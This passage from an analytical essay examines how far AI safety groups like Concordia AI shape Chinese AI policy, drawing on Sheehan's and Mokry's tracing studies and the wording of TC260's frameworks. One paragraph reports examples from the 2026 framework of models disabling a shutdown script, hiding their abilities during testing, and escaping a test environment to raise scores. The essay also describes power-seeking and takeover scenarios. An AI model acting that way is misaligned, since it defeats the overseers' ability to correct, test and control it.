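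Critics have mostly responded to the wider theory that China created the opposition to data centres. Two weeks before the institute published, Samm Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology relations, argued in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) that Chinese state media usually exploit disputes already under way in the United States and were probably doing so here. An analyst at Graphika, which studies social media, told WIRED in *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* that Americans were leading the online opposition. Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* pointed out that the institute's author, Sam Lyman, had been an adviser and speechwriter to Bessent, and that the work lacked rigorous independent investigation.

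In June OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese firm for provincial government clients, that had posed as Americans to complain about data centres. According to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, said that the debate already existed and that the company saw no sign the operation had succeeded. In *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, even Rosen (2026), who thought the discovery made Sanders's panel look worse, accepted that the operation had little effect. Neither account connects Xue or Zeng to the operation.

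The accusers relied on similar wording and close timing, which are weak evidence of who caused a policy in any country. The institute, for example, noted that Sanders's bill came 107 days after a coalition letter with similar demands, and treated the speed as a sign of coordination. An overconfident evaluator might make the same mistake about influence in Beijing.

Weak evidence can still harm the people it concerns. On 10 June, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Justice Department asking it to investigate foreign influence on AI infrastructure (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). He cited the institute and the panel, and described Tsinghua as a "crown jewel" of China's efforts to merge civilian and military technology. In a July letter, six House members went further (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026). They wanted the department to examine whether groups engaged in public advocacy on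 AI infrastructure or export controls should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to disclose it. In September, two House committee chairmen alleged that Beijing was exploiting tax-exempt groups (Nomani and Mizell, 2026).

The Cotton and Gooden letters don't mention Concordia AI, but they show how an American critic could use a claim of influence in China. Scholars senior enough to affect Chinese policy usually hold state posts and speak to state media. The same qualities that make them valuable partners for an AI safety organisation made Xue and Zeng suspect in Washington.

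American AI companies have their own reasons for caution. On the day of the panel, two Republican senators wrote to nine of them asking how they guarded against Chinese espionage, according to *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Given such concerns, the November news that Concordia AI had briefed OpenAI staff was potentially awkward for both organisations. Maxwell, relaying Politico's reporting, added that the trip included meetings with technology companies in New York and Washington and an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind had also taken part in discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

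Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng spoke openly about the visit, saying the conversations covered Chinese research, safety concerns and possible international coordination to slow the development of more powerful systems. Maxwell reported no evidence that the briefing changed anything at OpenAI, and no allegation that Concordia AI was acting for the Chinese government. But the article presented the visit alongside a new American-led pact to secure AI supply chains against China and a congressional investigation into companies that use Chinese models.

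Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, had little reason to be discreet. On 11 May, before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* opened with a reminder that he had convened American and Chinese scientists, and welcomed the news that the two governments would discuss AI. His supporters would probably approve, and he did not need a travel permit from a Chinese ministry.

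### What reaches the public record

A published claim can bring an organisation benefits such as reputation or funding, but it also carries risks, including harm to the organisation's contacts. If an organisation publishes only when the expected benefits outweigh the risks, its public record will be a biased sample of its work. Mentioning a conference that the Chinese government has already advertised carries almost no risk. Reporting that an official changed a sentence after a private conversation would impress funders far more, but the publicity might harm the official.

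An organisation's public record can greatly understate its influence on policy. Suppose an organisation has 30 achievements that are events, reports or translations, and 10 that are changes to policy. If it publishes 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, the public sees 27 events, reports and translations and one policy change. Policy changes then make up under 4% of the public record, although they were 25% of the organisation's achievements.

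An organisation that needs to convince a foundation of its worth can describe sensitive work in a confidential conversation and gain most of the benefit of claiming credit without publishing anything. The foundation may then know more than the public does, but it hears the claim from an interested party, with nobody present who could contradict it.

The public statements of people in this field fit the pattern, though they do not prove it. Concordia AI has publicised that it briefed more than a dozen organisations on its 2023 report about AI safety in China. Those it named, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute, are all outside the Chinese state. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) mentions Concordia AI's participation in the French AI summit as the reason the newsletter was late. Xue did claim a part in Chinese policy at the Sanders panel, but he cited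 the committee on which he and Zeng had drawn up governance principles, and voluntary commitments that Chinese companies signed in Shanghai, both of which were already public and had official approval.

Organisations sometimes keep even their meetings private. American AI companies, including OpenAI, met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023 to discuss AI safety, and the meetings became public only when the press reported them in January 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

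When the risks are low, an organisation may claim credit openly, as the Australian non-profit Gradient Institute does. Its *2025 Impact Report* lists "policy influence" first among its headline numbers and claims that the institute shaped 80% of the Australian government's AI guides for industry. According to the report, the government's National AI Centre engaged the institute in July 2025 to help develop national guidance, which the government released that October. A footnote separates the documents that the institute developed with the centre from one that the centre wrote with help from several organisations.

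The 80% figure is much less reliable than the account of that project. By Gradient's own count, 80% of the guides that one department published from 2019 to 2025 were "co-written or influenced" by the institute. Co-authorship is easy to check, but Gradient itself judged which guides it had influenced. It also does not give the number of guides, so 80% could mean four out of five or sixteen out of twenty. If Gradient had declined the work, the centre might have hired someone else who recommended much the same practices.

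Gradient Institute was more careful about claiming credit for Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2025. It listed its four formal submissions since July 2023, a co-authored paper and a presentation to officials, and acknowledged that many others had contributed. An outsider can look up the submissions and compare them with the result. If Gradient exaggerated, the department or a rival could contradict it without putting anyone in danger.

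Concordia AI works without those conditions. An official who confirmed its influence might get into trouble, and so might one who denied it in convincing detail. Comparing the two organisations' public claims therefore reveals more about political conditions in Canberra and Beijing than about which organisation achieved more. The two also do different work, and Gradient had a government commission to write about. Concordia AI may have influenced policy less than Gradient did, but its public claims would be modest either way.

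### Does silence count for anything?

These reasons for silence are also convenient for an organisation with nothing to show, which can hint at important conversations, cite the danger to its contacts and never have to produce a result. Silence therefore cannot count in an organisation's favour, because an organisation with no influence would also claim none, unless it was willing to lie or had fooled itself.

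The legal and political risks of claiming credit in China make an organisation's silence only weak evidence that it lacks influence. Suppose that in Australia 20% of influential organisations and 80% of those without influence would make no public claim. Silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.25, and an evaluator who began with a 30% belief that an organisation had influence should lower it to about 10%. If the figures in China were 90% and 95%, the ratio would be about 0.95 and the belief would fall only to 29%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible figures for China would barely change the evaluator's estimate.

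Some organisations may stay quiet to protect real contacts, while those without any can boast freely. This is a reason to be suspicious of loud claims about access to Chinese leaders, but silence is weak evidence of contacts because it is easy to imitate. Once funders began to reward discretion, organisations with no contacts would become discreet as well.

A funder can reasonably excuse an organisation from naming the official it persuaded and still ask for other kinds of evidence. For instance, an organisation can publish the wording or measure it favours before a draft policy appears, without revealing whom it has talked to. Outsiders can then compare the proposal with the eventual policy. A match wouldn't show that officials got the idea from the organisation, but if no later policy resembled the proposal, sceptics would have stronger evidence than the organisation's silence.

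## Has anyone traced experts' ideas into Chinese policy from public records?

Several researchers have compared what Chinese experts published with what their government later adopted. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traced the terms and requirements of two finished AI regulations to their sources. Mokry (2023), in *The construction of China's national interest*, compared more than 2,500 articles and reports by Chinese experts with official statements on foreign policy. Both found ideas that circulated among experts before officials used them, but could rarely show that officials got them from those experts.

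### From "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis"

Sheehan calls his approach "reverse engineering". He breaks a regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, then looks for earlier versions of each in state media, official documents and other publications. He also talked to people who had advised on the drafting.

The 2022 regulation on synthetic media suits this approach because its official name contains an unusual term, "deep synthesis". Few people in China used the term before the CAC did, and it was unknown abroad. Until then, Chinese journalists and officials had written about "deepfakes", as people did in English.

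Official concern about deepfakes began with face swaps. In February 2019 an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama with one actress's face replaced by another's. It went viral, and within two days he removed it and apologised. In April a legislative subcommittee announced changes to the civil code that banned people from using information technology to fabricate someone's likeness, explaining that "some ministries" had raised the problem of face-swapping. Around the same time, the CAC had an industry alliance set up a technical committee, led by the state think tank CAICT, to study deepfakes and recommendation algorithms.

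That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Newspapers and internet users criticised it as a threat to privacy and a source of misinformation, and journalists asked the CAC's deputy director about regulating it. In November the CAC and two other bodies issued rules requiring conspicuous labels on fabricated audio and video.

The term "deep synthesis" came from the Tencent Research Institute, the in-house policy think tank of the technology company Tencent. In a May 2020 report on AI-generated content, the institute proposed it as a replacement for "deepfake", which it called an "amateur and unscientific" name for the whole technology. Sheehan found that "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before this report. Tencent had a commercial reason to prefer a neutral word, because its games, film studio and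 streaming platforms could all use such content. The institute acknowledged the dangers of fraud and misinformation but urged governments to be tolerant and not to rush into regulation.

In December 2020 the party's Central Committee still used the older term "deepfakes" when it listed them among the internet problems that needed new law. Thirteen months later the CAC published its draft regulation on "deep synthesis". The word "deepfake" appeared only in an accompanying article, which explained that the draft was a response to the Central Committee's call.

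The links in this history vary a good deal in strength:

| Claim | Public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The viral clip led to the civil code change | The change came two months later, and the subcommittee mentioned face-swapping | Partly documented: the concern is on record, the clip's role is inferred |
| Zao led to the November 2019 rules | Timing, and press questions to the CAC | Inferred |
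| The 2022 regulation answers the party's call on deepfakes | The CAC's accompanying article | Documented |
| Tencent brought "deep synthesis" into policy debate | No earlier use in state media | Well supported |
| Tencent's report led the CAC to adopt the term | The term was rare and Tencent used it first | Inferred, by an unknown route |
| Tencent's report widened the regulation's scope | Both cover much more than face swaps | Speculative |

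Sheehan writes that it "remains a mystery" how the term entered the drafting. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up from others who had started using it. Either way, the CAC would probably not have chosen the term if Tencent had not promoted it, so there is a good case that Tencent influenced the regulation's wording.

It is much less clear that Tencent influenced what the regulation requires. The institute had widened the discussion from face swaps to many other kinds of AI-generated media to show how useful they were. The CAC adopted a similarly broad definition, and the regulation also covered generated text and image enhancement. Sheehan suggests that the report may have partly backfired, although regulators may have intended a broad rule from the start. The same could happen to an AI safety organisation if officials used its vocabulary in requirements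 it had never wanted.

### Delivery riders and a registry

Sheehan had better evidence for the origin of a provision in the other regulation, which covers recommendation algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu*, which belongs to a state-owned publishing house, described how the algorithms of two food delivery companies set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and sometimes died. The article caused a public outcry. In July 2021 seven government agencies told delivery platforms not to use "the strictest algorithm" when setting times. The CAC then added protections for workers to the recommendation algorithm regulation, which otherwise had little to do with labour.

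Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had prompted those protections. Nobody has given comparable testimony about "deep synthesis". The advisers are unnamed, but they had no obvious reason to credit a magazine, and their account would help explain why the rules include a provision so far from the CAC's usual concern with online content.

Even here, credit is hard to divide. The journalists relied on Chinese sociologists who had spent years surveying riders, and those sociologists had built on the work of American academics. The sociologists' research was available before September 2020 but had not led to a rule. If the outcry moved the CAC to act, the sociologists did contribute, but their influence depended on a journalist making their research widely known.

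The regulation also created a registry in which companies must file information about their algorithms, and this idea has too many possible sources to trace it to any one of them. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for such a registry in 2016. During the CAC's consultations, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies used. But the Chinese government has long kept registries of everything from construction projects to books, and the CAC had created one for blockchains in 2019. The CAC could easily have thought of an algorithm registry without hearing of Liu's proposal or New York's directory.

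The number of advisers also makes ideas harder to trace. According to Sheehan, the CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it, and it does not always publish their names. Even a researcher who was confident that an idea came from outside the CAC could have dozens of possible sources to consider.

### Comparing experts' publications with official statements

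Stories about influential Chinese foreign policy scholars are common. For example, Wang Jisi of Peking University proposed that China should "move West", and people often describe his proposal as an inspiration for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad. Mokry wanted to replace such anecdotes with a systematic test. She accepts that experts could have influenced a change in official policy only if the change appeared in their publications first. If it did, she reads the texts closely to judge whether they are linked.

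Mokry collected 97 official statements, including party congress reports, leaders' speeches and government policy papers. She also collected what 20 university scholars and nine think tanks published from 2010 to 2019. The scholars wrote 608 journal articles. The think tanks published 508 reports on their websites, and their staff wrote 1,421 journal articles.

Mokry divided the official sentences into actors, verbs, qualifiers and objects so that she could detect small changes, such as a move from "participating in" global governance to "leading" it. She then used software to search the experts' texts for the same themes and verbs. In 2019, for example, Chinese leaders began to describe the world as increasingly uncertain. A 2018 article had called growing uncertainty the main feature of international politics, and Mokry counted it as an influence on this change. She rejected another 2018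 article because it mentioned uncertainty only in a footnote about an Australian government paper.

Mokry expected experts' influence to depend on how close they are to the state and how far the state signals that it wants expert advice. She measured closeness by formal ties, such as affiliations, advisory posts, grants and awards, and by contact with officials. The state signals demand through its rules, its research funding and its leaders' speeches. Demand for think tanks' advice rose in January 2015, when the party and government issued a plan to give them a larger role in policymaking. Demand for university scholars' advice fell after December 2016, when Xi Jinping gave a speech that tightened ideological control over universities.

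In all, Mokry found 36 instances of influence by scholars and 85 by think tank analysts, distributed as follows:

| | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars close to the state | 67% | 8% |
| Scholars distant from the state | 25% | 0% |
| Think tanks close to the state | 22% | 23% |
| Think tanks distant from the state | 35% | 19% |

(Two passages of the thesis swap the scholars' 8% and 25%. The order above fits Mokry's other finding that 92% of scholars' influence came before the tightening.)

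The scholars' results match Mokry's expectations, but the think tanks' do not, because the distant ones did better than the close ones when demand was high. However, these percentages are shares of all the instances found, so they do not measure how often each group succeeded. Three of the four close think tanks produced at least 1,620 of the 1,929 think tank texts, or 84%. The five distant ones therefore wrote at most 16% of the texts but account for 54% of the instances. It would be surprising if the distant think tanks were that much more persuasive per article. One possible explanation is that the close ones put their best advice into internal reports, which Mokry could not read.

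The instances also vary in quality. In one plausible link, the scholar Liu Jiangyong wrote in 2013 that China should actively take part in drafting international law and rules, and two years later the government began to describe itself as doing more of this. Mokry also counted an article about security in Pakistan as an influence on official statements about regional integration, reasoning that integration requires solving such conflicts. She counted another article, from 2012, that gave an overview of regional cooperation seven years before the government described itself as more involved in it. Her concluding chapter, however, lists that change in the government's description among those that did not appear in the experts' writing at all.

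Mokry (2025), in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, gives an example for each condition. The distant experts worked at institutes in Shanghai and Guangdong that answer to local governments. Their reports identified faults in global economic governance and suggested how to reform it, and Chinese leaders have made such reform a priority since 2016. Mokry attributes the institutes' influence to high demand for think tanks' advice after 2015. Her thesis had listed this reform among the subjects on which experts had not anticipated official changes. The later article draws on her book, *Chinese Scholars and Think Tanks' Constructions of China's National Interest* (2026), for which she analysed 4,000 expert publications, and the larger collection may explain the difference. If so, researchers who don't find an idea in experts' publications may simply not have read enough of them.

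Mokry's main example among the close experts is Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing. In 2016 he argued that China should learn from how the United States had built its influence, by offering solutions that other countries could use. From 2021 China launched a series of global initiatives on development, security and civilisation. Mokry concludes that scholars like Wang, who had strong ties to the state, helped shape this ambition even though demand for scholars' advice was low. But Wang's recommendation was very general, and many other people, including officials, could have suggested something similar in the five years before the first initiative.

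### Meetings and brokers

Xin (2019), in *Chinese Foreign Policy Think Tanks’ Policy Influence*, used meetings instead of texts, comparing the number of meetings two institutes held about the Belt and Road Initiative each quarter with the number of central government documents that announced new policy on it. One institute belongs to the foreign ministry and the other to the Shanghai government.

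The institutes' meetings rose and fell together, and roughly in step with the documents. In 2015 the documents peaked in the second quarter and the meetings in the third, while in 2016 and 2017 both peaked in the second quarter. Xin's explanation is that top leaders set the pace for everyone. For instance, Xi promoted the initiative heavily in the spring of 2015, and the institutes needed time for research before they could hold meetings about it. If so, the pattern is evidence that think tanks respond to policy. Xin also assumed that officials who attend a meeting are bound to be influenced to some degree, which treats access as influence.

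Xin's findings about who attended are more useful. The foreign ministry's institute had good contact with that ministry but much less with the commerce and finance ministries. If AI policy is similarly divided, an organisation that knows diplomats well may have no way to reach the CAC officials who draft regulations.

Zhang's study of CAICT and a Tsinghua University centre as "boundary brokers" dealt directly with AI. The two organisations connect government, companies and academia, which Zhang treated as separate "communities of practice", meaning groups whose members share ways of working. The committee on deepfakes shows how such a broker works. The CAC wanted the work done, CAICT led it, and companies supplied examples of their software. This position would let CAICT shape what officials learn about a technology. But to show that CAICT changed a rule, one would still need to find a provision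 that the CAC would have written differently without it.

### Who had the idea first?

An expert who publishes an idea before the government does may not have influenced the government. Officials may have told the expert privately what was coming, or asked the expert to float the idea to see how people reacted. Mokry accepts this in *How Experts Shape Chinese Foreign Policy* (2026), an episode of the podcast Pekingology, where she said that she "can never be 100% certain about the directionality" and that influence runs both ways.

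Her two conditions do not solve the problem. Experts close to the state are better placed to influence policy, but they are also more likely to hear about it in advance. The same is true of experts when demand is higher, because the 2015 plan instructed government bodies to tell think tanks regularly what advice they needed. Most matches did come from close scholars in periods of high demand, but one would expect that even if scholars were only repeating private briefings.

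Mokry's two collections also differ greatly in size, with 2,537 expert texts and only 97 official ones. Suppose experts and officials both picked up an idea from elsewhere, and it was equally likely to appear first in any of these texts. An expert text would then come first 2,537 / 2,634, or about 96%, of the time. Even if influence guaranteed that an expert text came first, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.96, or about 1.04. This model is crude, since a party congress report covers far more subjects than a journal article, but it suggests that coming first is almost worthless as evidence when experts publish so much more than officials, and that Mokry's conclusions depend almost entirely on her close reading.

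The objection is weaker in some cases than in others. When Tencent proposed "deep synthesis", the leadership had apparently not settled on that term, since the Central Committee was still writing "deepfakes" seven months later. Tencent might have had a private understanding with the CAC, but it was not simply repeating the party's language. The drafting advisers' account of the *Renwu* article is also hard to reconcile with the idea that experts merely echo the party.

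A long delay also makes a tip-off less likely. In a 2010 book, a researcher at a Chinese polar institute called China a "near-Arctic state", although the Arctic is thousands of kilometres away. The government used the phrase in its 2018 Arctic policy, and officials are unlikely to have planted it eight years earlier. But in those eight years the government could have become interested in the Arctic for other reasons. Officials wanted an Arctic policy and found the phrase useful, and on Pekingology Mokry did not suggest that the researcher had persuaded them to have one.

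Researchers could also count how often experts take up an idea only after officials have used it. Mokry noticed some such cases and recommended this as future research. If experts followed officials much more often than they preceded them, her 121 instances would be weaker evidence of experts' influence.

A sceptic can go further and argue that most academic debate about AI governance in China has had little effect on policy. Sheehan's work cannot rule this out, because it does not count the proposals that failed, including ambitious ones such as scholars' drafts of a general AI law. Mokry's results also give this view some support. In the two areas of foreign policy she examined most closely, she could trace only about a quarter of the changes in official statements to scholars or think tanks. On internet governance, the subject on her list closest to AI, she found official changes that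 did not appear in the experts' writing.

The true share could be lower than a quarter, because some of her links are loose, or higher, because she could not see internal reports. Even if it is low, a few experts could still have mattered a great deal. Most proposals fail in any political system, and the *Renwu* case is good evidence that outsiders sometimes change a Chinese AI rule. But the sceptic can fairly demand that an organisation not treat a lively debate, or its own part in one, as a sign of influence.

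### From diplomats to AI regulators

Experts may have more room to influence AI regulation than foreign policy. Sheehan writes that the CAC is experienced in controlling online content but short of technical and legal expertise on AI, so it depends heavily on outside advisers. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that, at one meeting, CAC officials understood so little about algorithms that staff from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had to explain them with metaphors. Such officials need clear explanations of technical risks, which an outside organisation could provide.

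Mokry studied only what the government said about its foreign policy, and she warns that what it does can be quite different. In the South China Sea, for instance, China talks of settling disputes through negotiation while building fortified artificial islands. Her findings are a better guide to the language of AI diplomacy, or to a voluntary framework, than to binding regulation, because a new phrase in a speech commits the government to little, while a binding AI rule imposes costs on companies that may fight it.

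Demand from officials probably does matter in AI policy too. The Central Committee's call for AI safety oversight in July 2024 suggested that officials wanted ideas, and proposals made after it had a better chance than the same proposals would have had in 2019. But officials were also more likely by then to develop such ideas themselves, so an organisation's proposals could become more likely to be adopted without its influence growing as much.

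These studies are harder to apply to independent organisations. Mokry classed the Shanghai institute as distant from the state, but the Shanghai government funds it, and Xin found that it had closer links with central ministries than with local policymakers. Three of the five think tanks that Mokry's thesis classed as distant had no state affiliation, though one of them published only seven reports in seven years. MERICS considers the room for truly independent think tanks in China "negligible" and notes that even private ones work under political supervision. Mokry's results are therefore only mildly encouraging for an organisation like Concordia AI, and they do not cover foreign organisations.

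Sheehan's history includes foreign ideas. Almost every early article about deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, and one in the Beijing Youth Daily cited a video by Carnegie, where Sheehan works. New York's directory reached the CAC because a Chinese expert mentioned it, and nothing in his account suggests that New York was trying to influence China. Foreign organisations can evidently supply ideas to Chinese policy debates without access to any official, by publishing something that a Chinese expert finds useful.

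But those events took place between 2018 and 2021. A foreign origin is now a greater liability, so an expert might present such an idea without naming its source. The idea could still end up in a regulation, but a researcher working backwards from the text would have more trouble tracing its origin.

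## What does it show when an official document adopts a term?

AI safety organisations are especially interested in the term "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*), which is far more common than Tencent's "deep synthesis" was. TC260 has warned about loss of control in all three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, giving it more prominence or detail each time. Several organisations had raised the same concern before TC260 did, but so had scientists, foreign governments and state think tanks. The party had also spoken for years of keeping AI controllable.

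### Three versions of one warning

The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, released in September 2024, has a one-sentence entry on the risk of "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It says that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The entry comes last in the final list of risks, "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. TC260 proposed two technical measures for that whole group: checking data and outputs for discrimination, and equipping AI in key sectors with emergency controls. Only the emergency controls would help against a system that was trying to take over.

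TC260 expanded the warning in September 2025. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, gives the new wording in Chinese and English. Under the new wording, AI might undergo a sudden and unexpected "leap" (跃迁) in intelligence, then acquire resources and compete with people for control. The committee also added a governing principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), which called for strictly preventing any loss of control that threatened human survival and development. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes some matching countermeasures, including "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and a rule that people should keep the final decision at critical stages.

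The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (14 September 2026), treats part of the danger as already present. In the preface, the committee wrote that AI "has already shown" (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend that includes "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), in which AI systems improve themselves and use their new abilities to improve further. It called for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction would go beyond what people can foresee and control. A box in the main text describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities after noticing they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores.

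The principle on loss of control kept its name, "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" in the official English contents page, but its text changed. The 2025 version mentioned threats to human survival, while the 2026 version begins with "loss of control of agents' behaviour" (智能体行为失控), agents being AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Human survival still appears under another principle, and TC260 also called for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks. An organisation worried about human extinction could see the new principle as progress, because it covers products that companies already sell, or as a retreat from the most serious danger.

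### What "anquan" and "shikong" can mean

*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which can easily mislead English readers of these texts. The framework's English title uses "safety", but its first and third versions both count foreign export restrictions among AI's "inherent" risks. Those restrictions could cut off China's supply of chips and software, which few people abroad would call an AI safety problem.

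The best-known example is a clause from the party's Third Plenum, the Central Committee meeting of July 2024. The official English version called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Concordia AI pointed out that official translations of some earlier documents had used "security" instead. The Chinese term, *anquan*, can be translated as either word, so the change may have been only in the translation. Someone who compared only the English texts might still conclude that the party had changed its mind, and an organisation that had spent the year promoting AI safety might take some of the credit.

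The translation's use of "oversight" also blurs what the party promised to do. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) and China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) both use a more literal translation, an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". "Regulation" suggests firmer action than "oversight".

The clause's position in the document is a better guide to its meaning than either translation. Sheehan found it in a subsection on public security, following food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity, in that order. A separate section covered the content that generative AI produces. He concluded that the clause was about large-scale threats to the public, not political speech. The commentaries that followed were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the People's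 Daily, the party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology". The plenum is therefore reasonable evidence that the leadership was worried about AI disasters, but not that it had any particular disaster in mind.

*Shikong* is an everyday word for things getting out of hand, and its English equivalent, "loss of control", is about as common. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* mentions definitions of "loss of control" from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. TC260 has used the expression in several senses. In 2024 it applied the term to systems such as self-driving cars that fail after misuse or an attack. In 2025 it wrote of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might obtain it. In 2026 it used *shikong* for a single robot that malfunctions and disrupts a group of robots. Counting uses of the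 term would mix all of these senses with the takeover scenario.

The official English version of a document can also make a measure sound stronger than it is. In the English that CISS quotes from the 2025 framework, developers "will be required" to test regularly for the risk of losing control. The parallel Chinese text describes developers testing regularly but has no word for "required", and the framework is voluntary. An evaluator who relied on the English could wrongly report a new legal duty.

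### Who wrote about it earlier?

A dated list of earlier uses can rule out some claims of credit, even if it cannot identify the source. Chinese scientists were writing about the danger well before 2024. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-authored a paper arguing that a self-improving AI system could set off an "intelligence explosion", with catastrophic results unless people took precautions. Sheehan describes Gao as the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. In May 2024 *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024) warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Its co-authors included three prominent figures at Tsinghua: the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, and the policy scholar Xue Lan, who later spoke at Senator Sanders's panel.

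Chinese officials could also read about the risks of advanced AI in their own language. *国际人工智能安全报告* (Bengio, 2025), the Chinese edition of the International AI Safety Report, lists Zeng Yi as China's nominee to the report's expert panel. Later that year, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes the framework as organised around "yellow lines" and "red lines".

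| Date | Source | Relevant idea |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Xi Jinping | AI must be safe, reliable and controllable |
| 2021 | Gao Wen and co-authors | Self-improving AI could cause an "intelligence explosion" |
| September 2021 | Science ministry's expert committee | AI must always be under human control |
| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | AI must always be under human control |
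| October 2023 | First IDAIS meeting | Joint statement on reducing the risks of advanced AI |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit in Britain | China and 28 other parties sign a declaration on those risks |
| February 2024 | TC260's technical document | Deception, self-replication, self-modification |
| March 2024 | IDAIS meeting in Beijing | Five red lines, including replication and power-seeking |
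| May 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Xue and others | "Irreversible loss of human control" |
| **September 2024** | **Framework 1.0** | **AI could try to seize control** |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | Scientific review, with a Chinese nominee on its panel |
| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Yellow lines and red lines for advanced models |
| **September 2025** | **Framework 2.0** | **Sudden "leap"; principle on preventing loss of control** |
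| **September 2026** | **Framework 3.0** | **Recursive self-improvement; loss of control of agents** |

The Beijing meeting of IDAIS is a weaker candidate for the source of the 2024 warning than it first appears, because TC260 had already written about self-replication in February, a month before the meeting. The meeting took place six months before the warning, and prominent Chinese scientists signed its statement, which set five red lines: autonomous replication, power-seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. TC260 listed versions of the first four among its risks. But according to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang had already used the phrase "red line" about human control over AI in January. The scientists' first meeting, in October 2023, could still have contributed to any of this.

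Two details in the 2024 entry also make IDAIS a less likely source. The committee left out deception by AI systems, although it was one of the red lines and TC260 itself had mentioned it in February. The committee also included self-awareness, which was not a red line. A likelier source for that idea is a set of safety tests for AI models that a Chinese industry alliance working with CAICT released in April 2024. The tests contained questions about AI "consciousness", such as whether a model was hostile to humanity. But self-aware machines are also common in science fiction, so the mention of self-awareness is weak evidence for any particular source.

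Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab cannot have introduced the term through their joint framework, which came out ten months after TC260's first version. They could have influenced the September 2025 additions, either through the published text or by discussing drafts with the committee. However, the "leap" resembles the intelligence explosion in Gao's paper, and so does the recursive self-improvement that TC260 added in 2026. Gao had better access to the leadership than either organisation, and he published the idea four years before the first of these additions.

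Scholars also borrow from officials. Li Qiang, a legal scholar (not the premier), wrote the CISS glossary entry on loss of control in December 2025. He found no definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature and based his own partly on TC260's wording. He defined it as a system failing to run as people intend, or people being unable to effectively supervise it and intervene. A month earlier, Zeng Yi and a Cambridge researcher had led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. As quoted in *AI Safety in China #24*, the report refers to "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development", nearly the same wording as TC260's new principle. Anyone who found that phrase in a later policy and traced it to Zeng's report would have missed its earlier official use.

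### Where else could the wording have come from?

Part of the principle on loss of control is an old official formula. In both 2025 and 2026, the principle ends by calling for AI to remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). The science ministry's expert committee had used this idea in 2021 and Xi had used it in 2023, so no organisation that began work after that can claim credit for it. The formula does not explain why the principle includes the takeover scenario, though. Sheehan thought that when senior leaders called for "controllable" AI in earlier years, they were mostly thinking of national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. Xi used similar language on his visit to Washington in September 2026, and Lee asked whose control he meant.

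Foreign governments may have made it respectable to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI. By signing the Bletchley declaration, China publicly accepted that these risks called for international cooperation. Ten months later, a Chinese standards body could write about them with less fear of seeming alarmist. But Sheehan noted that China had other reasons to sign, especially the fear of losing its place in international rule-making, and the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone.

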